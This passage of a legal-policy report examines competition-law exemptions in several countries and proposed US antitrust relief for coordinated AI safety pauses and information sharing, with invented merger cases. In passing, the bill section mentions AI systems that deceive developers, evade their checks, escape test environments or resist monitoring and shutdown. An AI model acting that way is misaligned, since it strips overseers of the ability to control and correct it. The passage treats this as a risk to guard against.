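*The Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021* concerned carbon dioxide from CF Fertilisers' plants. It applied retroactively from 30 September 2021 and expired after four months under its expiry clause.

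Another order from 2021 suggests that "exceptional and compelling" can mean something less than an emergency. At the Premier League's request, the government let it renew its British television contracts for three years without the usual tender. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Government publishes Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order*, the league argued that the pandemic had caused serious financial losses at every level of football. If lost football income can meet the test, a credible risk of catastrophe from AI should meet it easily, though weak arguments might meet it too.

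### South Africa's block exemptions

South Africa's trade and industry minister can exempt a category of agreements under section 10(10) of the Competition Act after consulting the Competition Commission. This block exemption covers any agreement that meets its terms. Companies can also ask the Commission to exempt their own agreement under section 10.

Ebrahim Patel, then the minister, issued the Department of Trade and Industry's *COVID-19 Block Exemption for the Healthcare Sector, 2020* (2020) on 19 March 2020. It lifted the bans on restrictive agreements between competitors and between suppliers and customers. According to Acts Online's *COVID-19 Block Exemption for the Healthcare Sector 2020* (2020), its only permitted purposes were to contain the national disaster and to improve access to health care, for instance by letting providers share facilities. The exemption was to last as long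 as the official state of disaster, unless the minister withdrew it earlier (Acts Online, 2020). Tying an exemption to a state of disaster is a simple way to make it temporary, because nobody has to end it separately.

In May 2023 Patel issued two more exemptions because of the country's electricity shortages. The Department of Trade, Industry and Competition's *Energy Suppliers Block Exemption 2023* (2023) covered energy suppliers, and its *Energy Users Block Exemption 2023* (2023) covered energy users. The department said the exemptions would help companies increase supply, reduce costs and secure backup power. Under the users' exemption, as published by Acts Online in *Energy Users Block Exemption, 2023* (2023), competitors may buy backup power together or share generating capacity, but they still may not fix the prices they charge their customers.

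According to Acts Online, the energy users' exemption has, since an amendment in January 2026, stayed in force until the minister withdraws it, taking into account the electricity shortage or "the state of an industry in distress". An industry can be in distress for reasons unrelated to electricity. The distress wording resembles the second ground of Germany's old section 8, under which a minister could permit a cartel to rescue failing companies.

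South African ministers do not need an emergency to grant an exemption. Patel's successor, Parks Tau, issued one to promote exports (LawLibrary, *Block Exemption for the Promotion of Exports, 2025*, 2025).

### Australian authorisation

In Australia, companies can ask the competition authority, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), to authorise an agreement that might break competition law. The ACCC can do so if the likely public benefits outweigh the likely harm, and authorisation protects the companies from legal action over the agreement. The same body considers both competition and other public interests, as in a South African merger review.

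In March 2026 the conflict in the Middle East disrupted Australia's fuel supply. Between 1 and 24 March, the ACCC received more than 3,000 reports about fuel from consumers and others, according to its *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* (2026). The Australian Institute of Petroleum asked the ACCC to let its members, Ampol, bp, Mobil and Viva Energy, coordinate. The ACCC granted interim authorisation within days. The companies could exchange information and decide together where to send fuel, but they could not discuss prices.

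The OECD adds that the ACCC set conditions. The companies had to follow the government's priorities for maintaining supply and support independent distributors, which might otherwise have run short while the large companies supplied their own stations.

The ACCC consulted the public only after it had granted the interim authorisation. This order makes sense in an emergency because the ACCC can still change or end the permission after hearing objections. It also had some experience from the pandemic, when it allowed refiners to coordinate, as the ACCC's *Oil companies authorised to cooperate to secure fuel supplies during COVID-19* describes.

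One authorisation can prompt requests for others. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the Minerals Council of Australia wanted similar protection for large fuel users such as mining companies.

Australia has since made the procedure faster. Under a law announced on 14 May 2026, a minister can declare that "exceptional circumstances" exist. The ACCC can then use a streamlined process to authorise conduct or exempt a whole class of it, even retroactively, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *ACCC gains fast track exemption and authorisation powers in exceptional circumstances*.

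### Israel's gas exemption

Section 52 of Israel's Economic Competition Law covers agreements as well as mergers. The law requires the economy minister to consult others before using it. The section's only known use was the 2015 gas exemption.

The Supreme Court's ruling on the gas fields did not limit security to weapons or military threats, but it required stronger reasons for more serious restrictions of competition. A government could probably treat a serious AI danger as a security matter under this ruling, but one case from the gas industry is weak evidence of what the court would accept.

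### Voluntary agreements in the United States

The voluntary agreements of the US Defense Production Act fall under its section 708. According to the OECD note, the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. The president finds that conditions exist which pose a direct threat to national defence or to programmes that prepare for it.
2. Companies enter into a voluntary agreement to help meet defence needs.
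3. The Department of Justice reviews the agreement in consultation with the Federal Trade Commission.
4. The companies carry out the approved agreement under government oversight and report on what they do.
5. The authorities review the agreement periodically and decide whether to renew it.

The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement shows how this can become a permanent arrangement. The American armed forces sometimes need more ships than they own, so commercial shipping companies coordinate how much capacity each will provide and share operational information. Without the exemption, this coordination could raise concerns under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The authorities have repeatedly found that the military needs the agreement and that it restricts competition only to a limited extent. Its latest renewal runs through 2029.

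Companies that take part get a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, whether brought by the government or by private parties such as customers. The defence covers only what the companies do to carry out the approved agreement. It would not protect shipping companies that used a sealift meeting to fix freight rates for ordinary commercial customers.

The defence also does not cover claims under foreign antitrust law. This may matter little for military shipping but a lot for AI, because frontier AI developers sell to customers around the world. If several American developers delayed a model under an approved agreement, the European Commission could still investigate them, as could any other competition authority whose market the delay affected. The companies would need permission in each of these places or good reason to expect that nobody there would object.

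The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives weaker protection to joint research and production ventures. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically, and companies that notify the government in time generally risk paying only actual damages instead of three times that amount. The Act does not make an otherwise illegal agreement legal. It could help developers who want to study safety methods together, but it would help companies that agree to hold back their products much less. A 2026 bill would create a separate exemption for AI.

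### How the systems compare

| System | Who decides | Trigger | Duration | Supervision and publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, until 2005 | Economics minister | Overriding reasons of the economy and the common good, or danger to most of an industry | Limited in time | No opinion from the Monopolies Commission |
| Britain | Minister, by order | "Exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy" | From a few months to no end date | Orders are public; the first grocery order also required notification and a public register |
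| South Africa, block exemptions | Minister, after consulting the Commission | Varies: the pandemic, power shortages, exports | Until the emergency ends or the minister withdraws the exemption | Published in the Government Gazette |
| Australia | ACCC | Public benefit outweighs public harm | Temporary in the fuel case | The ACCC sets conditions, monitors them and can revoke permission; public consultation |
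| Israel | Economy minister | Foreign policy or state security | Depends on the exemption | Consultation before the decision; the Supreme Court reviewed the only known use |
| United States, section 708 | President makes the finding; Department of Justice reviews the agreement | Direct threat to national defence or preparedness | Periodic renewal | Oversight, reporting and transparency requirements |

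Britain's system is the fastest and most flexible, but it depends heavily on the minister's judgment. The American system has more checks before companies can act, so it suits a danger that officials can foresee. In Australia, an authority with experience of cartels writes the conditions, but its staff may know little about the danger itself.

Most of the recent permissions were also easier to justify than a coordinated pause would be. They helped companies keep supplying fuel, food, health care or ships, and several expressly excluded price agreements. A pause would delay or withhold a product, which could raise the price of what remains on sale even if the companies never discussed prices.

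The German cigarette and drug-sample agreements are better precedents in this respect because their stated aim was to protect people's health by having companies hold something back. Parliament later replaced each agreement with a law that also bound companies that had not joined.

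## What antitrust relief has been proposed for AI safety agreements?

The most detailed proposal is an American bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would let AI developers share information about certain dangers, and agree to delay a model if they first notify the Justice Department. Some would prefer new guidance from the competition authorities, while others think existing law already allows enough cooperation. The Trump administration has criticised the companies' request for an exemption.

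### Safety as a defence in American courts

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a coordinated pause could also be illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

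In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts "ordinarily" condemn limits on output without considering the reasons for them, because such limits are so likely to harm competition. The NCAA, which organises American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court made an exception and considered its reasons, because teams cannot run a league without some common rules, but still found the limits unlawful. AI developers would need a different argument to have their reasons considered, since each can build a model without the others.

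Developers might lose even after a full hearing. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, in which Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who said they had paused because the race was too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

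The engineers' ban applied to every project, dangerous or not, whereas developers could limit a pause to models that fail a safety test. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with such a pause because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who are not party to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the harms differ mainly in scale.

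If a court finds an agreement illegal, the companies may have to pay three times the damage they caused. Customers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal authorities choose not to. Felstead thinks these risks deter companies from making agreements that a court might have allowed.

It is hard to tell how much fear of antitrust trouble limits safety collaboration. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only those already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that this fear may explain the limit. But the companies may just not have wanted to show a competitor their unreleased work.

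### How the design of a pause changes the risk

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most developed scheme for a coordinated pause. As Felstead describes it, it works as follows:

1. Frontier AI developers have their models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
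4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the scheme has defined.

Alaga and Schuett offer several versions, and the antitrust risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

| Version | How developers commit | Antitrust risk according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
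| Mutual auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | In between |
| Formal agreement | The developers promise each other to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |

Suppose that, under the auditor version, one developer's model turns out to be capable of designing a pathogen. The auditor tells two other developers to stop work on similar models, and their contracts require them to comply. The three developers have promised each other nothing directly, which makes the arrangement easier to defend. But one developer's failed test still limits what the others can produce. A court might also infer an agreement among the three if each had signed only because the others did.

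The measures that make a pause reliable also help to prove that an agreement exists. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. If the developers put these terms in writing, they would give a plaintiff the terms of the agreement.

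A purely voluntary pause avoids this problem but may not happen. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

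A promise by a single company can become an agreement once someone accepts it. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a competitor without the competitor's consent. Felstead thinks that carrying out the promise might therefore violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies to agreements. The charter doesn't define precisely which projects qualify or when the commitment takes effect, so the case may never arise.

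A law requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with anyone. Felstead calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### What the authorities could do without a new law

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, calling them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In March 2026 Felstead proposed bringing the guidelines back with explicit protection for safety research. In June he added that the guidelines could explain when the authorities would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

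By then the two authorities had opened a joint public inquiry. According to the Justice Department, they are asking whether new guidance would be useful and what it should contain, so the inquiry may not lead to new guidance. Felstead reports that several respondents have asked for protection for safety cooperation between AI developers.

Companies can also request a business review, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan before they carry it out. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers can do more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

 

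Guidance from the antitrust authorities could reassure companies that want to test each other's models or report accidents to each other, since a court would probably apply the rule of reason to such work anyway. It would do less for companies that want to agree to pause AI development. The authorities can explain how they intend to enforce the Sherman Act, but they cannot change it, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general do not have to follow their view.

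The authorities have not sounded eager to relax the rules either. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He also wanted to make sure companies did not break the law by sharing information and collaborating.

In March, Felstead suggested that Congress amend the cooperative research statute, which excludes agreements that restrict output, to allow restrictions with a demonstrable link to a danger. The process for allowing them would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. Alternatively, he suggested, Congress could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Banks–Schiff bill follows the second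 model but extends it to pauses.

### Which dangers the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* applies to "covered" security risks. In simplified form, these are the potential for AI to do any of the following:

- be stolen, copied, developed or used by China or another listed country in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
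- disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health
- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to monitor it, control it or shut it down
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these dangers
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a listed country

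The fourth item covers loss of control, including cases where an AI system deceives its developers or evades their checks. Self-improvement alone does not count, so developers who wanted to stop automating their research would have to connect that automation to, for example, a substantial risk of losing control.

Job losses and misinformation are not on the exemption's list of dangers, so developers could not use the exemption to slow down for those reasons. But a danger does not have to be likely to qualify, and most items on the list refer to what AI has "the potential" to do. Any private companies can use the exemption, not only frontier AI developers.

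### Sharing information and agreeing to delay

Section 3 of the bill contains two exemptions. The first lets companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. If one developer discovered that its model could escape from a common type of test environment, it could warn the others and send engineers to help them. It would not have to notify the government. The companies it helped would have to use the help for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.

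The second exemption covers agreements to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. This is broad enough to include almost any coordinated pause, from holding back one model for a month to stopping all training runs above a certain size. It also includes limits on testing, which could make sense if a test were dangerous.

The bill also bars companies from fixing prices, dividing markets, organising boycotts or exchanging price information, but this restriction applies only to the first exemption. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the restriction as a guardrail for the whole bill.

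The gap would usually make no difference, because companies that used a pause to raise prices would fail the bill's purpose test. But some safety measures resemble the forbidden conduct. One developer might give up biology models and another hacking models, which would divide a market between them. Or several developers might refuse to supply a careless competitor, which would be a boycott. Under the second exemption, the developers could argue that these were lawful limits on dangerous AI.

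### Notice without approval

Before starting a coordinated delay, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not have to supply evidence or say when the restriction will end.

Developers also do not need to get the department's approval or wait for a reply, so they could stop training the same day they send a notice. This speed would be valuable if a dangerous capability appeared suddenly, but nobody outside the companies has to examine the danger first. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, requires the government's prior approval.

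The bill sets no expiry date for the exemption or for agreements made under it. It lacks the time-limited and transparent process that Felstead proposed, although Congress could easily add one. For example, an agreement could lapse after 90 days unless the companies sent a new notice with evidence that the danger remained.

### Burden of proof

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill counts a purpose as exclusive if no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action serves other purposes.

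This could be difficult for companies in an expensive race. Suppose five developers delay their next models, and one company's internal emails show that its managers were pleased to save several billion dollars on chips. A plaintiff would argue that saving money was a substantial part of the purpose. The company would reply that it welcomed the saving but had not paused in order to save money, and a court would have to decide which was true.

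But the companies would not have to prove that their pause made anyone safer, that the danger was likely or that a milder measure would have failed, so a sincere pause could qualify even if it was a mistake.

The defence also does not stop customers or others from suing, and the companies might have to hand over documents and give evidence before a court accepted the exemption. The defence would therefore reduce, but not end, the legal uncertainty that Felstead describes.

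### Confidentiality

The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret. They would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the department could use them only to seek an injunction under section 4 of the bill.

Some secrecy is justified because a notice might explain how to misuse a model or where its safeguards fail. But the bill would also hide which companies had agreed to pause and what they had agreed to stop. The department could publish those facts without the technical details, so that customers would know about the agreement and could challenge it.

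Read literally, the limit on how the department can use a notice might also prevent it from asking the government's own AI experts for a general assessment of the danger, though it could presumably consult them when preparing to go to court.

### Injunctions

Under section 4, the attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law. The companies lose their protection if they cannot prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the attorney general shows that the agreement is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall.

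A pause could increase the overall danger from AI by letting a less careful developer take the lead. If American companies stopped training and a Chinese company did not, the attorney general could argue that the pause had increased the danger from foreign AI more than it had reduced the danger from American AI. The judge would then have to forecast AI development in both countries, probably with much of the evidence classified. An administration that disliked pauses would have a strong incentive to make this argument.

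Under the bill, the attorney general could not get an injunction against a pause merely because its harm to customers far outweighed its safety benefit, as long as the companies' purpose was genuine and the pause did not increase the covered risks. The bill does not require anyone to weigh safety against competition, as a German minister or a South African tribunal does for a merger.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

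Banks and Schiff first tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. They submitted it as an amendment on 13 July, ten days before introducing the separate bill. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the amendment on the pages that begin with *Senate Resolution 801*, an unrelated tribute. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which keeps it available without debate.

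The July amendment would have let companies exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delay. The separate bill lets them "enter into agreements" to delay, so it more clearly protects a pause itself as well as the talks that lead to it. But the bill has a stricter test for autonomous self-improvement, which must create a "substantial" risk of another danger rather than the "reasonable" risk the amendment required.

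*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The exemption seems to have been dropped during later negotiations. AI companies were still asking for one at the time of the report, so none had become law by then.

### September 2026

The argument became much more public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. He wanted the American government to mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

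Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. But Altman did not think OpenAI had to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting to work with others on safety.

At a Georgetown University event on 15 September, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies cooperate. He stressed that he was speaking for himself and that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

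Trump had rejected the calls for regulation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. By calling this "moat-digging", the administration accused the companies of trying to protect their position by keeping competitors out.

Some members of Congress were also unsympathetic to an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies one, because they could use it to collude.

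On 29 September, technology leaders signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House. News that the FTC would investigate AI companies over possible harm to consumers came a day later, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). The accord may have made cooperation politically easier, but signing it did not create an exemption from the Sherman Act.

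### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their complaint alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

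The plaintiffs rely mainly on Amodei's essay and the replies to it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies would make AI more dangerous.

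The case could depend on whether there was an agreement. Competitors may say in public that they like an idea without committing to anything, and Amodei was asking for permission to hold talks. But the companies' most senior people replied within hours, so the plaintiffs can argue that the replies amounted to acceptance. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers received less than they would have otherwise, which is difficult if the companies kept releasing models.

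The Banks–Schiff bill might not have protected the companies even if it had already been law. They could have relied on the first exemption for exchanging safety information. But if a court found that they had agreed to slow down, they would have needed the second exemption, which requires notice before the slowdown begins, and an exchange of social media posts would not have met that requirement.

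### Who wants an exemption?

The bill has an unusually broad group of supporters, including Google, the safety organisations Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and experts at the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, both conservative think tanks. Representatives George Whitesides and Bob Latta have backed the effort in the House.

Most of the supporters quoted by Senator Jim Banks's office talk about sharing information, particularly to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI argues that companies will "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats once they can coordinate without legal risk. Others mention loss of control. None explicitly defends an agreement to delay a model, and the office's list of key provisions does not mention delays. Support for the bill is therefore weak evidence of support for a coordinated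 pause.

The case for sharing information is strong because a stolen model or a system that evades its developer's control could harm people far beyond one company, and a warning does not usually raise prices. Gail Slater of the think tank American Compass accepts that exchanges between competitors can harm competition but thinks the bill keeps this risk small.

A pause needs a stronger justification because it takes something away from customers. Supporters of a pause can cite *Professional Engineers*, which suggests that a court might refuse to consider the safety argument, a problem that a statute can solve but guidance cannot. Those who prefer existing law could reply that companies have not yet used all their options, such as asking the Justice Department for a business review of a limited scheme. That seems a reasonable first step for joint testing, but a favourable review would not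 have prevented the September lawsuit.

Ferguson's suspicion has some basis, because the companies asking for relief are among the most powerful in the industry, and a pause would give them time to recover their costs before an expensive next round. But an exemption for a pause would not by itself exclude competitors. A newcomer that had not joined could continue and catch up, unless the members persuaded the government to stop it or refused to supply it with something it needed. Competitors are therefore most at risk when a pause comes with new licensing rules or a boycott, and the bill would protect them better if its ban on boycotts also applied to delays.

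Felstead wants legal protection for safety cooperation but opposes a general exemption for AI developers, favouring a narrow one with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. European law would still apply to any agreement that affected European markets. Felstead quotes the EU's general position that joint research is most likely to bring progress if the companies contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". That position would support joint work on safety tests, but it would do little to help companies that agree to stop AI development.

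## How would each system handle an AI safety case?

No government appears to have used a public-interest override to make AI development safer, so the three cases here and the companies in them are invented. The laws are those in force in December 2026.

### Case 1: Two developers want to merge to end a race

Alder and Birch are frontier AI developers. Each releases models before its safety staff are ready, because it expects the other to release first. They want to merge, and they argue that one careful developer would be safer than two racing ones. They compete for the same customers, so competition authorities would probably want to prohibit the merger.

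In Germany, the economics minister would probably never get to decide. The European Commission alone reviews mergers with an "EU dimension". According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*, a merger has one if the companies' combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have an EU turnover above €250 million. An exception applies if each company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, so a merger between two large German supermarket chains can stay with the Bundeskartellamt. Alder and Birch sell across Europe, so the exception would not apply to them. If the Commission prohibited their merger, the minister could not override the decision, because the minister can only override prohibitions by the Bundeskartellamt.

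If the two companies sold little in Europe, the case might stay in Germany. The minister could then treat protection from dangerous AI as an overriding public interest, because section 42 has no closed list of aims. It would be harder to show that the merger provides this protection. If other frontier AI developers remained, the merged company would still have rivals to race against. The safety argument would be much stronger without those rivals, but the merger would then create a monopoly.

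The minister could also do little to keep the merged company careful. A ten-year duty to test every new model would probably violate the German ban on continuing supervision. A one-off change, such as giving an independent board a permanent veto over releases, would be easier to defend.

Alder and Birch could raise safety with the European Commission as an efficiency defence. The April draft of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026) allows for "collective benefits" to wider society. These count only if the customers who lose from the merger largely overlap with the people who gain, and if the gains fully compensate those customers. The overlap would be easy to show, since an AI company's customers would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. But the companies would also need verifiable evidence of the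 benefit, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much a merger would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They would also have to show that the benefit depends on the merger, when a temporary agreement between them might reduce the risk as much.

Britain has left the EU, so the CMA could review the merger separately. But White & Case report that the CMA may defer or narrow its review of a global merger that other major authorities are already investigating.

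If the CMA did find harm to competition, the minister would need a public-interest ground that covers AI safety. The Enterprise Act lists media, financial-stability and public-health grounds, but has not included national security since 2022. The public-health ground comes closest, because AI could help someone design a pathogen. But that ground protects Britain's ability to fight a health emergency, which the merger would not improve.

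So the minister would need a new ground, such as preventing catastrophic harm from AI systems. As in the Lloyds case, the minister could intervene at once and ask Parliament to approve the ground afterwards. If Parliament agreed, the minister could clear the merger after the CMA's first review, despite the harm to competition.

But a quick clearance might come without safety conditions. If the law limits commitments as Lloyds and HBOS argued, a minister who thought the merger was clearly good for safety could not ask Alder and Birch to promise anything in return.

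Section 31 of the National Security and Investment Act might let the minister, without a vote in Parliament, direct the CMA not to prohibit the merger. But the minister must first call in the merger, which requires a reasonable suspicion that it may create a risk to national security, and Alder and Birch say the merger would reduce such a risk. The minister might instead call it in over a different risk, such as a spy stealing both companies' models from a single site, and then clear the merger once the companies had dealt with that risk. Nobody knows whether a court would accept this use of the power.

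South Africa's authorities would review the merger if the companies did enough business there. Four of the five public-interest grounds, such as employment and the spread of ownership, have little to do with AI safety. The other is the merger's effect on an industrial sector or region, which the Competition Commission already reads to include pollution. Like an AI accident, pollution can harm people who never bought the product. It would not be a huge step to extend this ground to the danger AI poses to, say, the country's banks or power stations.

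The Competition Commission asks whether an effect is more likely than not. If Alder and Birch said that their race had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the disaster would fail this test. They could reply that the relevant effect is the reduction in risk, which might be nearly certain even though the disaster is unlikely. The Tribunal has never had to choose between these readings. Even if it accepted the second, it would have to weigh a small reduction in risk against a large loss of competition.

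### Case 2: A merger raises no competition problem, but the buyer is careless

Fern is a frontier AI developer. It closely guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and holds back models that fail its safety tests. Cobalt, a large American software company with poor security, wants to buy Fern and plans to close its safety team. The two companies do not compete, and no competition authority objects to the merger.

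The German minister could not use section 42 to stop the merger, because it only lets the minister permit mergers. The government might be able to act through foreign-investment screening, but that would not cover a German buyer with equally poor security.

Britain has the most suitable power. The government can review Cobalt's purchase of Fern under the National Security and Investment Act even though the purchase does not harm competition, and could do so even if Cobalt were British. Fern's models can find flaws in software, so the purchase would probably fall within the Act's definition of the AI sector, and Cobalt would have to wait for approval. The minister could then make a final order requiring Cobalt to keep the weights on secure computers, limit who had access to them and follow an approved security plan. The government has already imposed similar conditions on other buyers.

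The minister could make the order only if satisfied that a risk to national security was more likely than not. Theft of the weights by a foreign state would be a straightforward example. Loss of control over a model might also qualify, because the Act does not define national security. A chatbot that gave harmful advice to teenagers probably would not. The risk also has to come from the purchase, so the Act would give the government no power over any equally dangerous models that Cobalt already trained itself.

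In South Africa, the Competition Commission would have to assess the public interest even though the merger does not harm competition. It could argue that criminals might steal a Fern model and use it to attack South African banks, and treat this as an effect on an industrial sector. It would look for a condition that addressed the harm, such as regular independent security checks, before considering a prohibition. If Fern's safety team worked in Cape Town, the employment ground might protect it, but only because its members would lose their jobs. The separate security review for foreign buyers would fit better, but it is not in force.

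Cobalt might also avoid merger control by hiring Fern's researchers instead of buying the company. Microsoft hired staff from the AI company Inflection in 2024, including two of its founders. According to White & Case, the European Commission at first considered this a merger under EU rules, because Microsoft had allegedly obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's market position. After a court ruling in another case, the Commission concluded that it had no jurisdiction. In April 2025 the CMA closed its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI after finding that Microsoft did not have enough influence over OpenAI for merger control to apply. The British security law also covers assets, so it could probably apply to a licence to use Fern's models, but it would be less useful if the researchers simply changed jobs.

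### What could an EU member state do about the careless buyer?

If Cobalt's purchase of Fern had an EU dimension and the European Commission cleared it, a member state could still block the purchase or attach conditions under Article 21(4) of the EU Merger Regulation to protect a legitimate interest other than competition. The article does not let member states permit a merger that the Commission has prohibited, so it could not have helped Alder and Birch.

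Governments and the European Commission have argued for years about how far this power goes. The Commission's draft merger guidelines, published on 30 April 2026, were the first to cover the question. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the final version on 7 December. That version keeps the draft's guidance on when member states may intervene in mergers that raise no competition problem, and it applies to mergers notified after 1 January 2027.

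Under the April draft, a member state can act to protect public security, media plurality or the financial soundness of banks and insurers without asking first. Hogan Lovells' *Merger, she wrote (Part 3)* (2026) explains that for any other interest, the member state must notify the European Commission and wait for approval. The Commission then has 25 working days from a complete notification to decide. A government that cites public security must still notify if there is reasonable doubt about its real purpose.

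A government worried about Cobalt would therefore want to rely on public security. Freshfields' *Where national interest ends* (2026) quotes the draft's standard, which requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". A real chance that criminals would steal a model able to disable power grids could well meet this standard. Purely economic aims, such as keeping a promising AI company in French hands, do not count.

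The government would have to name the specific risk and provide evidence of it. Sharing that evidence could be awkward if it came from spies or described how to misuse the model. According to the draft, the European Commission may be unable to accept a security measure if the member state refuses to supply even a non-confidential summary. British ministers face no comparable check by an outside body when they make a final order.

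Cobalt's nationality would also matter. The draft presumes that companies from one member state do not threaten the security of another, and a government that claims otherwise must substantiate it. Governments have more room to act against buyers from outside the EU, such as Cobalt. But Freshfields point out that, under EU Court of Justice case law, a company based in the EU does not lose its protection merely because it has foreign shareholders. Cobalt might therefore try to buy Fern through an Irish subsidiary. Nationality is also a poor guide to safety risk, since a careless French buyer could lose the same weights.

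The draft treats a ban as more likely to be unlawful than conditions that pursue the same aim, and it applies similar scrutiny to a review so slow that the companies abandon the deal. A government could fairly safely require Cobalt to secure the weights. The condition would be safer still if the government coordinated it through the EU's foreign-investment screening system and followed the European Commission's opinion on the purchase, because the draft presumes that such measures are compatible with EU law.

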